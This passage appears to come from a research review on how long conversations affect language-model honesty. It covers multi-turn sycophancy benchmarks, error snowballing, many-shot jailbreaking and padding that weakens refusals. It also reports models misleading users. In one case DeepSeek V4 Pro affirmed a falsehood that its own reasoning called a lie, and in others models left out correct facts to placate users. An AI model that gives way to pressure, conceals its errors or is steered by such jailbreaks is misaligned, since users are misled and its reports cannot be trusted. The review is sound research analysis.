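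*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) uses a better control. The researchers first sampled the model's answer to each moral scenario 21 times to learn how settled it was. Claude Sonnet 5 judged it acceptable in all 21 samples to pour water on an open wound to clean it. The model changed this verdict after a fairly confident remark from the user but kept it after a control line, so re-asking alone is unlikely to explain the change.

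The format of the question also affects how large the shift appears. After reading progressive texts, Grok 4 switched sides on about 20% of the political questions. When it instead rated its agreement from 0 to 100, its ratings barely moved from its starting position on average. Some of the switches may therefore have been noise or come from questions on which it was already near the middle. After reading conservative texts, Grok 4 shifted a lot on both measures, switching sides on 34% of questions and moving its ratings by 37 points.

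Geng and colleagues also tested whether the models' actions changed. In one scenario, the model works at a border checkpoint and must approve or deny an applicant who lacks the required documents. A judge model counted a denial as support for stricter immigration controls, although the tested model may only have been following the entry rules.

In tests with two to ten rounds of persuasion, GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4's stated opinions changed early, while their actions kept changing as the conversation got longer. Asking only for opinions after a few rounds could therefore miss later changes in what a model does. But the action measure seems noisier than the opinion measure. Gemini 2.5 Pro's actions changed in 23.6% of cases after research, almost as often as after reading (25.6%).

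### Wrong answers

A wrong answer to a factual question is closer to deception than a changed opinion is, provided the model gives the right answer in an empty chat. Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026), in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, tested 999 yes-or-no questions from a benchmark called BoolQ and also let the models answer "I don't know". Each question came either alone or as the last message of a conversation of 6, 11, 16 or 21 turns. There were four kinds of history:

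- Procedural messages asked the model to confirm how it would answer, for example that it would not guess.
- On-topic messages asked about subjects related to the question.
- Messages with invented terms asked similar things about things that do not exist.
- Misleading messages nudged the model towards the wrong answer. If the right answer was yes, for instance, the user asked the model to promise not to say "Yes" just to please them.

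The first three kinds are benign. With no history, Qwen2.5-7B answered 72% of the questions correctly, Phi-4-mini 61% and DeepSeek-7B 14%. DeepSeek-7B answered 44% incorrectly and 42% with some form of "I don't know".

Neergaard and colleagues report the effect of length as regression coefficients. A positive number in the table means that the odds of a correct rather than a wrong answer rose as the conversation got longer, and "n.s." means the result was not statistically significant.

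| History | Phi-4-mini | DeepSeek-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | +0.043 | +0.115 | +0.085 |
| On-topic | +0.011 | +0.028 | −0.004 (n.s.) |
| Invented terms | +0.022 | +0.023 | −0.002 (n.s.) |
| Misleading | +0.013 | +0.008 (n.s.) | −0.015 |

If the regression counts length in turns, a coefficient of 0.085 means that fifteen more turns multiply the odds of a correct answer by e^(0.085 × 15), or about 3.6. Accuracy fell significantly only for Qwen2.5-7B with misleading messages, where fifteen more turns would multiply the odds by about 0.8. Qwen2.5-7B also said "I don't know" less often as that conversation grew. No model became significantly less accurate as the benign conversations grew.

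The procedural history is the closest to neutral in the study, but by turn 21 the user has asked the model to avoid guessing, rely on widely accepted facts and read the question carefully. These instructions, rather than the conversation's length, may explain the improvement. The coefficients also leave out "I don't know" answers, so a model could improve its ratio of right to wrong answers by declining the hard questions. Phi-4-mini may have done this, since it answered "I don't know" more often as conversations of every kind got longer.

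In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a more natural source of error, a user who keeps suggesting other diagnoses. They gave 17 models questions from medical exams and published clinical cases, using this procedure:

1. The model chooses between the correct answer and one wrong answer.
2. If it chooses correctly, the user offers another wrong answer and asks whether it would like to stick or switch.
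3. This continues until the model switches or no wrong answers remain.

The user only offers alternatives and never argues for them, so the history is benign. (Repeated pushback from users is covered under sycophancy.) A model shows conviction if it keeps the correct answer to the end. For comparison, Guo and colleagues also gave each model all the options in a single message.

On MedQA, a set of questions based on US medical licensing exams, average accuracy was 57.4% when models saw all the answer options at once and 41.0% when they saw them one at a time. This loss, which Guo and colleagues call the "conversation tax", varied greatly between models. GPT-5.2 fell from 90.5% to 89.8%, Llama 3.1 70B from 73.6% to 56.3%, and Qwen 3 32B from 70.2% to 5.9%.

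Part of the tax comes from answering in stages, which gives the model more chances to go wrong regardless of the history. Suppose a model gets 90% of two-way choices right and a question requires three of them. Even if the history has no influence, the model will get all three right only about 73% of the time. To separate the two effects, a researcher could present each pair of options in a new chat, multiply the success rates, and compare the product with the success rate in the full conversation.

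The Qwen 3 models seem to have been guessing. The 8-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions all scored between 13.2% and 13.5% on the four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Each of these questions requires three choices, and tossing a coin for each choice would succeed 12.5% of the time. The models may have had trouble with the stick-or-switch format itself, in which case their scores would be weak evidence of how they respond to a patient's suggestions.

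Guo and colleagues also removed the correct answer, so that the right response was to keep choosing "none of the above". GPT-5.2 did so to the end on 69.5% of the MedQA questions and 49.0% of the clinical cases. They report that staged presentation lowered abstention on MedQA by an average of 32.4 percentage points. However, the baseline abstention figures are identical to the accuracy figures from the other test, so the comparison may not be like for like.

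A model that never switched would have perfect conviction but would ignore good suggestions, so Guo and colleagues also measured flexibility. After a model had rightly chosen "none of the above", the user suggested either the correct answer or another wrong one. On MedQA, GPT-5.2 accepted 93.1% of the correct suggestions and 4.2% of the wrong ones, while Qwen 3 32B accepted 47.7% and 49.2%. Guo and colleagues call this second pattern "blind switching" and say most of the models tend towards it. But on average the 17 models accepted 65.7% of the correct suggestions and 36.3% of the wrong ones, so the typical model did distinguish somewhat between the two.

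A switch from a right answer to a wrong one is only weak evidence of deception here, because the model first chooses between two options, and a model that guesses will be right half the time. The test would measure honesty better if the researchers had first screened the questions in an empty chat, as some sycophancy studies do.

### Refusals in padded contexts

*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) varied length more directly by inserting up to 200,000 tokens of padding into an agent's context. The agents had to complete harmful and harmless tasks with simulated tools, such as web search and social media. The padding was random tokens, fiction, Wikipedia articles related to the task's category, or descriptions of other tasks, and it came before or after the description of the real task. Results with a given padding can therefore be compared with results without padding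 and with results from other padding of the same length. The study measured refusals and task completion. No user chatted with the agent, so the study provides only indirect evidence about benign drift.

Padding affected refusal rates on harmful tasks differently across models. GPT-4.1-nano's rate rose from about 5% without padding to about 40% with 200,000 tokens, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80%. Hadeliya and colleagues give Grok's final rate as about 10% in their abstract, but as half the starting rate in their results, which would be about 40%. GPT-5 refused often at every length tested, and DeepSeek V3.1's rate was fairly stable until the model neared its maximum context length.

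The changes in refusal rates may not mean that length made one model more cautious and another more dangerous, because both models also became much worse at harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on these tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. A model that has lost track of its task may say it cannot help, and the judge model may count this as a refusal. Another model may produce something too confused to count as a refusal, so its refusal rate falls even though it has become no more willing or able to do harm. Deception rates measured in very long contexts would have the same problem.

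The decline in general performance affects the results at shorter lengths less. Grok 4 Fast's refusals began to fall after about 5,000 tokens, but its performance on harmless tasks collapsed only between 50,000 and 100,000. GPT-4.1-nano's refusals rose instead, and the rise also began before its performance on those tasks dropped sharply. Some of the change in refusals may therefore not be due to the decline in general performance.

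The headline figures also come from prompts padded with random tokens after the task, whereas in a chat the newest message comes last. Hadeliya and colleagues compared the two positions on two models, and both models' performance declined more slowly when the padding came before the task.

### Tasks revealed over several turns

Ability can also fall in much shorter conversations. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split tasks into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them over several turns. One task asks how long it will take Jay to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the numbers one at a time in later turns. The histories were benign, and they measured how well 15 models completed tasks such as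 writing code, solving maths problems and summarising documents.

Models scored about 90% on average when they received the full instruction in one message and 65% when they received it in pieces over several messages. The relative drop averaged 39% across models and tasks. As a control, Laban and Hayashi listed all the pieces in one message. Models then did 95% as well as with the original instruction, so splitting it had lost little information.

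They ran each task ten times per condition and calculated two further measures from the scores:

aptitude = 90th percentile

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude fell by 16% on average in the split conversations, but unreliability rose by 112%. The models' best attempts were still fairly good, but their worst became much worse. Minimizing sampling randomness in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini made single-message answers much more consistent but improved consistency much less in the split conversations.

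Another experiment comes closest to keeping the question fixed. At the end of the split conversation, the user repeated every piece of the task in one message, which contained the same information as the list in the control. GPT-4o scored 76.6% after this conversation and 90.9% in the control, which had no earlier turns. GPT-4o-mini scored 66.5% and 84.4%. Repeating the whole task did not fully undo the effect of the earlier turns.

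Laban and Hayashi found that models often guess at missing details, answer too early and then rely too heavily on their earlier answers. These errors can easily be mistaken for dishonesty. Suppose the car buyer asks what her loan will cost before mentioning the interest rate, and the chatbot assumes 4% and gives a total. At turn 12 she says the rate is 7%, but at turn 20 the chatbot repeats the old total. As with the outdated battery warranty, a judge model might label this reply deceptive when the chatbot had only failed to update its first answer. A researcher could check by asking the chatbot which interest rate it used.

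Researchers disagree about the cause of the drop. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models can do the tasks but misread what the user wants. Neither explanation involves an intention to mislead. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the test on newer models and still found a drop, of about 14 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and about 16 for Grok 4.5.

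### Length or content

The same study by Li and colleagues includes the cleanest test of length. They replayed finished conversations with the user's messages unchanged, but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. This shortened the history and also removed the content of the replies, so in another condition they repeated the word until each replacement had as many words as the original reply.

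In the 264 conversations tested both ways, the short version raised scores by 6.9 points and the full-length version by 6.8. Shortening the history seems to have made very little difference, although the margin of error allows for almost four points either way. A long run of one repeated word is also an unusual kind of history. The effect of the replies' content varied by task. Across all the conversations, removing the replies raised scores by 22 points on tasks that required calls to software tools and lowered them by 13 points on coding tasks.

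Other results suggest that content matters more than length. Laban and Hayashi divided the same tasks into two to eight pieces and found that two were enough to make GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini unreliable. More pieces made little further difference. Drawing on earlier research, *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) attributes many failures to links between turns, such as an early constraint that the model later drops, rather than to long context itself. In the padding experiments, GPT-4.1-nano did best on harmful tasks when the padding was fiction and worst when it was descriptions of other tasks, even at equal lengths.

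Geng and colleagues found that a few sentences could have nearly as much effect as a book. On ten political topics, Grok 4 changed its answer in 90% of cases after reading conservative texts, and in 77% after reading only the ten sentences most closely related to each topic. Removing the 200 most closely related sentences left the rate at 90%, so the general slant of the text was also enough to change its answers. These percentages come from only 30 combinations of text and topic, and Grok 4 shifted far more on them than on the full set of questions.

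Length matters in some conditions. When Geng and colleagues lengthened the reading from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens, conservative texts generally changed more answers, though the longer texts also contained more argument. Progressive texts tended to have their effect early or not at all. The clearest damage from length itself is that some agents collapse at around 100,000 tokens.

Ordinary chats are usually much shorter than that. If each reply is about 400 tokens and each user message about 50, forty turns come to about 18,000 tokens. In a conversation like the car buyer's, the content probably matters more than the length.

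## Many examples in the context and the model's own earlier replies

A language model can learn a task from examples in its context, without further training. If a prompt lists five English words with their French translations and ends with a sixth English word, the model usually gives the French translation. Researchers call this in-context learning.

A conversation supplies examples too. By the car buyer's fortieth message, the context holds thirty-nine examples of how this assistant answers this user. If most of them are cheerful and leave out drawbacks, the model is more likely to write another reply like them. In-context learning doesn't require anyone to have chosen these replies as examples.

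### The many-shot curve

The best-known evidence comes from *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), which tested an attack that fills a prompt with hundreds of examples of an assistant behaving badly and then makes a harmful request. Harmful replies became more likely as the number of examples grew, following a power law. Each doubling of the number of examples cut the negative logarithm of a harmful reply's probability by roughly the same proportion. The study used adversarial histories and measured harmful replies, not deception.

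Harmless tasks follow the same kind of curve, so the attack seems to exploit normal in-context learning, which also operates in friendly chats.

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) later derived the curve from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. In experiments with GPT-2 models, the Bayesian curve fitted as accurately as existing ones. In newer models, it also predicted when examples would bring back behaviour that safety training had suppressed. This suggests that such training makes the behaviour unlikely at the start of a conversation but does not remove it.

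### How examples shift the odds between characters

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) extended the Bayesian account in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. In their account, a model's behaviour depends on the odds between candidate characters, and each example shifts those odds towards the character that was more likely to produce it.

Suppose the odds start at 1 to 999 that the car chatbot is behaving as a pushy salesman rather than an honest adviser, and that a salesman would be 1.5 times as likely as an adviser to give each of its replies. After n replies the odds are 1.5ⁿ to 999. They are about even after 17 replies, since 1.5¹⁷ is roughly 985.

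The change looks sudden, even though every reply multiplies the odds by the same factor. Over the first ten replies, the chance of the salesman rises from 0.1% to 5%, so a researcher who stopped testing at turn 10 would see little wrong. Over the next ten, it rises to 77%.

In practice, each further example counts for less. Bigelow and colleagues express this with the formula:

log odds after N examples = b + γN^(1 − α)

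Here b is the log odds at the start, γ is the weight of the first example, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later examples lose weight. The simple case above has α = 0. If α is 0.5, the first reply still multiplies the odds by 1.5, but the hundredth multiplies them by only about 1.02. The same change in behaviour then takes far longer:

| Chance of the salesman | Replies needed if α = 0 | Replies needed if α = 0.5 |
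|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 5 | 25 |
| 5% | 10 | 100 |
| 30% | 15 | 225 |
| 50% | 17 | 290 |
| 77% | 20 | 400 |
| 96% | 25 | 625 |

The crossover also depends heavily on the starting odds. If they were 1 to 99, it would come after about 11 replies in the simple case and about 128 with α = 0.5.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They filled its context with up to 128 yes-or-no answers that matched a persona, such as a narcissist, and measured how likely it was to answer the next question the same way. This likelihood rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off as they added examples. They also shifted the model's starting odds of answering like the persona by adding a vector associated with that persona to its activations. The formula predicted the model's answers at vector strengths not used to fit it, with a correlation of 0.98, and the number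 of examples needed for the model to adopt the persona, with a correlation of 0.97. These results are averages over many prompts, so they don't show that anyone could predict the turn at which the model's behavior would change in a single conversation.

The effect should be weaker in an ordinary conversation. Every example in these experiments pointed to the same persona, but most of the car chatbot's replies would fit an honest adviser nearly as well as a salesman. If a salesman is only 1.05 times as likely as an honest adviser to give each of the thirty-nine replies, the probability of the salesman persona rises from 0.1% to about 0.7%, even without diminishing returns. A frank reply about the loan would lower it again.

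Bigelow and colleagues also used off-policy histories, meaning that the examples came from existing datasets rather than from the tested model's own replies. If a model followed Bayes' rule exactly, its own replies would cause no drift on average, because it would produce salesman-like replies only as often as its current odds implied. In a few conversations, a chance salesman-like reply early on would raise the odds of the salesman, while in the rest the odds would move further towards the honest adviser. A rise in the average deception rate would have to come from the user's messages, or from a model that gives its own replies more weight than Bayes' rule allows.

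### Narrow examples and broad misbehaviour

Examples can also change a model's answers on subjects they don't mention. Researchers first saw this in models fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad answer, and named it emergent misalignment. In 2025, Afonin and colleagues reported that bad examples in the context could have the same effect without any fine-tuning.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, showed Gemini 3.1 Pro eight questions with reckless answers about either money or extreme sports, then asked it one of 64 other questions, many on unrelated subjects. A judge model labelled about 31% of its replies misaligned after the financial examples and 32% after the sports ones. The rates were nearly as high on the 35 questions that had nothing to do with money, danger, health or crime. In one reply, the model advised a user who felt isolated after moving abroad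 to cut off all contact with friends and family at home. The examples were deliberately harmful, and the study measured misaligned replies, not deception.

Examples of false beliefs are closer to the subject of deception, and they also led to misaligned replies, though less often. The table shows the share of coherent replies that the judge labelled misaligned:

| Number of examples | Risky financial advice | False beliefs |
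|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.6% | 3.3% |
| 4 | 39.7% | 16.1% |
| 8 | 39.7% | 14.3% |
| 16 | 27.4% | 17.2% |
| 32 | 9.4% | 15.6% |
| 48 | 14.1% | 9.4% |
| 64 | 7.8% | 12.7% |

Two financial examples were enough for the full effect, and adding more eventually weakened it, partly because the model refused more often. These rates therefore don't follow the many-shot curve. Liu and colleagues used only one set of examples for this test, so the decline may be due to the particular examples added or to the longer prompt.

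Harmful content did not have this effect by itself. When the same eight answers appeared as documents to consult, the misalignment rate stayed below 1%. When the researchers added an instruction to continue in the same style, the harmful documents led to misaligned replies to 54% of the unrelated questions. Harmless documents of the same length, with the same instruction, led to no misaligned replies out of 70 on either subject. That is reassuring, although 70 replies are too few to rule out a true rate of a few per cent.

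The test most like a real conversation placed the reckless answers in earlier assistant turns. In that test, Gemini's misalignment rate was only 5% for finance and 1% for sports, and Grok 4.1's was zero. Telling the models to continue the pattern raised Gemini's rates to 52% and 46% and Grok's to 35% and 19%. Without that instruction, Gemini's rates on the same questions had been above 50% when the examples were listed in a single message. A few bad replies in a chat may cause much less misalignment than the many-shot experiments suggest, because the chat format doesn't present them as a pattern to complete.

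GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned replies even with the list format, although Liu and colleagues collected only 32 replies from each model per condition.

### Earlier mistakes in the context

A model's own errors are also examples of how it answers. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) wrote questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered wrongly and then justified with a false claim. When asked separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 87%. Such a claim fits the definition of deception because there is evidence that the model had the correct information. But the model may have made the claim only because it had already given the wrong answer.

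In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured this snowballing in long factual answers from newer open models. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter version, it was 1.71 times as likely. The larger model was still more accurate overall. Its claims were unsupported 29% of the time after a supported claim, compared with 74% for the smallest model, which implies rates of about 50% and 80% after an unsupported one.

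Neighbouring claims often concern the same obscure detail, so a model can get both wrong without the first error causing the second. Chakrabarti therefore intervened between the two claims, using a stronger model's probabilities to steer the choice of words. This prevented 21–60% of the second errors. The result suggests that much of the damage happens after the first error, but the stronger model's knowledge may account for some of the improvement. The errors also occurred within single replies, so the result doesn't show what happens over several turns.

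Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested the effect across turns. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In every turn the user named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. To find out whether earlier mistakes led to more mistakes, the researchers rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The model only had to update the latest total correctly, so errors already in the history did not count against it.

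The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models became. Large models that answered without written reasoning, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history but got worse as the share of errors rose. Length can't explain the difference, because the number of turns was the same. Asking models to check their earlier work did not fully solve the problem, but showing them only the most recent turns helped considerably.

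Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that the models' reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Many current chatbots also reason before they reply, so this kind of error may spread less in them. But updating a running total requires only the last number and the new word. The car buyer's questions depend on much more of the conversation, so a model that reasons about them will often have to refer back to its earlier replies.

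Errors can carry over from one reply to the next in real chats. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for code that plotted data with one method and later asked for a different method. The model copied a setting from its old code into the new code, where it caused a bug. When the researchers removed the old reply, the model wrote correct code. They call this kind of carry-over "context pollution". Across their sample of real conversations, however, hiding all the model's earlier replies made its answers modestly worse, because some users' messages referred to those replies.

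Li and colleagues looked for individual replies that made a model's later work worse. They took 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than when given the whole task at once, replaced one earlier reply at a time with "Acknowledged", and had the model write everything after it again. In 64% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the result, but most replacements made no difference. The 64% is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose conversations that had gone badly and tried about six replacements in each. Still, the result suggests that a few replies matter much more than the rest, so a study that measures only the average effect of a long history could miss a large effect of one sentence.

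The assistant's earlier replies can also influence a judge model. *LH-Deception* found more deception when its auditor read the whole history, but *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) reports that a model checking a conversation anchors on the assistant's earlier reasoning when that reasoning is visible. A judge that reads thirty-nine confident replies about the car may adopt their assumptions. Evaluators could guard against this by giving the judge a separate list of the facts, or by having it check the last reply against the user's messages before it reads the assistant's earlier replies.

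### Consistency or concealment

These experiments give good evidence that one wrong statement can make another more likely, at least within a reply or in a repetitive task, but they don't show why. A model might continue a pattern of errors, stick to an answer because it has already given it, or make a second false statement to conceal the first from the user. Concealment isn't necessary for the effect, because errors led to more errors in the running totals even though the model had nothing to hide.

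The best evidence for consistency-seeking comes from *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. The model then received advice, supposedly from another model, and chose again. The researchers showed the model its original answer in some trials and replaced it with "xx" in others. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13% of trials when the original was visible and in 33% when it was hidden.

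The difference disappeared when the researchers told the model that the visible answer came from another model. The model changed the answer in 33% of trials, compared with 31% when the answer was hidden. This counts against simple copying, which should not depend on who gave the answer. It does not distinguish consistency from concealment, because both should apply only to the model's own answers.

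Kumaran and colleagues also tested the model with a visible answer that was plainly wrong. The model had to say which of two numbers was even, a task it could do perfectly, but the researchers replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed this answer in 75% of trials, compared with 9% when its own correct answer was visible. In the other 25% it repeated the wrong answer, although it had the information to reject it and nothing in the task gave it a reason to mislead anyone. Some of the advice supported the wrong answer, so the model's apparent earlier choice may not have been the only cause.

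A model's confidence does not show whether it is lying or mistaken. In Chakrabarti's study, the models' uncertainty rose at the first unsupported claim and fell by half within a single token. Later unsupported claims also varied less when the researcher sampled the answer repeatedly. This is consistent with a model that has come to treat its first error as true, but a deliberate lie could look just as confident. The "chain of deception" cases in *LH-Deception* are also ambiguous, because a model that supports one dubious figure with another could be trying to hide a problem with the first or treating it as true.

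An experiment could separate these explanations by planting a false reply about winter range at turn 5 of the car conversation. At turn 40, the buyer would ask either a question whose honest answer exposes the error or an equally difficult question about something else. If the planted reply made false answers to both questions more common, the model would probably be continuing a general pattern. If it affected only answers to the question that exposes the error, the researcher could have the model write a note that the buyer will never see. A model that has stuck to its earlier answer should repeat it in the note. If the note gives the correct range but the reply to the buyer does not, that would be strong evidence of concealment.

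## Sycophancy over many turns

The user's messages are also part of the conversation history, and they can shift the model's answers towards what the user believes or hopes. A misleading answer of this kind is probably deceptive if the model answers correctly when the conversation doesn't include the user's view. If the model gives the same wrong answer either way, it is mistaken rather than deceptive.

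Users can influence a model through pressure, by repeating a disagreement, as in the earlier experiments where debates changed models' opinions. They can also influence it through familiarity, as the model learns who they are and what they like, even if they press no view. Most research is on pressure, but the car conversation is closer to familiarity.

### Five turns of disagreement

The starting point for much of this work is SYCON Bench, which Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*. It has 500 opening prompts, each followed by a scripted conversation of five turns:

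- In 100 debates, the researchers assign the model a side, and the user answers every argument with the same words of disagreement.
- In 200 conversations about stereotypes, the user asks for advice in a way that assumes a stereotype, then defends it with personal experience, other people's experience, outside evidence and the claim that the trait is innate.
- In 200 conversations about false beliefs, the opening question takes something untrue for granted, and the user goes on insisting that it is true.

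GPT-4o labels each reply 1 if it holds the expected position and 0 if it does not. Turn of Flip is the turn of the first 0. Number of Flips counts how often the label changes from one reply to the next:

Number of Flips = Σ 1[yₜ ≠ yₜ₋₁], for t = 2 to 5

Here yₜ is the label of reply t, and the bracketed term equals 1 when the label has changed. Suppose a user insists that cold weather does not affect car batteries, and the model holds firm twice, gives way, recovers and gives way again. The labels are 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, so Turn of Flip is 3 and Number of Flips is also 3. (Some of the published averages are below 1, so Hong and colleagues seem to count the opening turn as 0. Turn of Flip would then be 2, and a model that never gave way would score 5.)

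The better models almost never abandoned their side in a debate. Their average Turn of Flip was 4.97 for o3-mini, 4.67 for GPT-4o and 4.47 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All three scored just under 3 on false beliefs, and GPT-4o scored only 1.23 on stereotypes. In a debate, the instructions specify which side to defend, but in the other conversations the model has to notice the false belief or stereotype itself.

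The debates are weak evidence about deception, because a model does not have to believe the side it is told to argue. The tests on false beliefs are more relevant, but a low score on them is ambiguous, because a model that does not know the correct fact fails at the first turn without having given in to the user.

### Up to 25 turns of pressure

Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, extended the test to 25 turns and separated ignorance from giving way. They used 100 questions based on false beliefs and 100 based on stereotypes. Each run goes as follows:

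1. The model answers the question.
2. A judge model scores the reply from 4, for firmly holding the correct position, to 0, for collapse. A reply counts as a collapse only if the model states the false belief as a general truth in its own voice.
3. If the model has not collapsed, a simulated user reads its reply and writes a one-sentence challenge. The user chooses from 24 tactics, which are 23 kinds of fallacy and plain disagreement, and has to add something new each time.
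4. The run ends when the model collapses or after 25 turns.

The simulated user sincerely believes the false claim, so the history is benign. However, few real people would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns. The table shows the percentage of false-belief questions on which each commercial model had collapsed by a given turn, including those it got wrong at the start.

| Model | Wrong at turn 1 | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 15 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
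|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | 25 | 45 | 53 | 58 | 65 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 | 42 | 62 | 70 | 72 | 74 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 50 | 76 | 85 | 90 | 92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 51 | 93 | 96 | 97 | 97 |

The models resisted stereotypes better than they defended facts. By turn 25, GPT-5.6 Terra had given in on 20% of the stereotypes, Claude Sonnet 5 on 21%, DeepSeek V4 Pro on 55% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 62%. Tang and colleagues suggest that safety training penalises models for endorsing stereotypes, but that no comparable training teaches them to defend a fact against a persistent user.

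A test that stopped at turn 5 would have missed many of these failures. But the figures in the table can only rise as turns are added, because a run ends at the first collapse. A model with a constant 10% chance of giving way to each challenge would collapse in 34% of runs after four challenges and 92% after 24, without becoming more compliant.

The table also allows a rough estimate of the chance that a model gave way at each turn if it had not done so earlier. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the chance rose from about 15% per turn between turns 2 and 5 to about 32% between turns 6 and 10, so repeated pressure seems to have made it more likely to give way. The chance stayed near 14% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and near 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and fell from about 12% to 8% for Claude Sonnet 5. These averages could hide some effect of repeated pressure, because the questions on which a model gives way easily drop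 out first.

Many of the collapses were probably deceptive. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that traffic lights detect the metal in cars, while the user insisted that the lights weigh the cars. At turn 12 the model agreed with the user. In its written reasoning, it had described agreeing as a lie and planned to include a corrective note, but it left the note out of its reply.

Tang and colleagues had another model read the reasoning at each collapse. On the false-belief questions, the reasoning still contained the correct fact in 83% of collapses for both DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in 50% for Claude Sonnet 5. The counts seem to include questions the model got wrong from the start, so the share among real reversals may be somewhat higher. But a model can mention a fact and then reject it, so a mention does not prove that the model still treated the fact as true.

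The collapse rate also doesn't count deception by omission. In a single reply, a model can side with the user and leave out the correct fact without stating the false one. GPT-5.6 Terra gave at least one such reply in 21 of the 35 runs in which it never collapsed, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 21 of 26. A car buyer who stopped reading after such a reply would be misled about winter range, even if the model later corrected itself.

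The kind of pressure mattered as well as the amount. With SYCON's fixed scripts, DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed on 20% of the false-belief questions by turn 5. It collapsed on 33% when a simulated user adapted to its replies but had only SYCON's four strategies, and on 50% when that user had the full set of tactics. Emotional appeals seemed especially effective. The model's position weakened on 44% of turns with an emotional appeal, compared with 22% of turns with plain disagreement. On false-belief questions, it weakened on 80% of turns in which the user said the exchange made them feel stupid or dismissed. But the simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have turned to emotional appeals when the model's position was already weakening.

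Results from other studies are mixed on whether more turns make models more sycophantic. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) reports sycophancy in 7.0% of medical answers in multi-turn conversations and 2.5% in single-turn ones, though one model stayed below 1% in both. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Spreading pressure over several turns made their reasoning more sycophantic on pathology images but less so on the other image sets.

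### Giving way or changing one's mind

A change of position is a failure only if the model had no good reason for it. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) argue that counting flips cannot distinguish justified changes from unjustified ones. They wrote 55 scenarios in which the user presents valid new evidence partway through, and the model should revise its answer if the evidence contradicts it. They used GPT-5.6 Luna as the assistant and scored its conversations with SYCON's method, treating its first answer as the position to hold.

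The method counted a flip in 25 of the 55 conversations. In 14 of these, the model was right to change its position, and the paper's own judge model found nothing wrong. The judge found failures in the other 11, but they were unrelated to the flip. It also found failures in nine conversations without a flip, in which the model kept accommodating the user without changing its position.

This is a serious problem for counting flips in real conversations, where users often bring new evidence. It affects SYCON's own results much less, because its users never give the model a valid reason to change its mind. Pulipaka and colleagues say they are not claiming that SYCON mismeasures how long a model keeps a position. The same defence applies to SPINE, where the user is always wrong.

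The choice of judge model can matter as much as the definition of sycophancy. Pulipaka and colleagues also repeated a test from SycEval, an earlier benchmark in which a user objects to an answer about maths or medicine. As the judge, GPT-4o found sycophancy in 93 of 400 exchanges, while Gemini 3.8 Flash found it in 40 of the same exchanges. Even among those 40, nine were correct revisions, and in 11 the tested model had kept a correct answer but worded it differently from the reference answer.

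Their own benchmark uses a simulated user who follows a plan but adapts to the model's replies. Its conversations have five turns, which Pulipaka and colleagues count as ten because they number each message. They scored eight models on 390 scenarios designed to provoke sycophancy:

| Model | Conversations with a sycophantic failure |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 26.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% |
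| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.8% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% |

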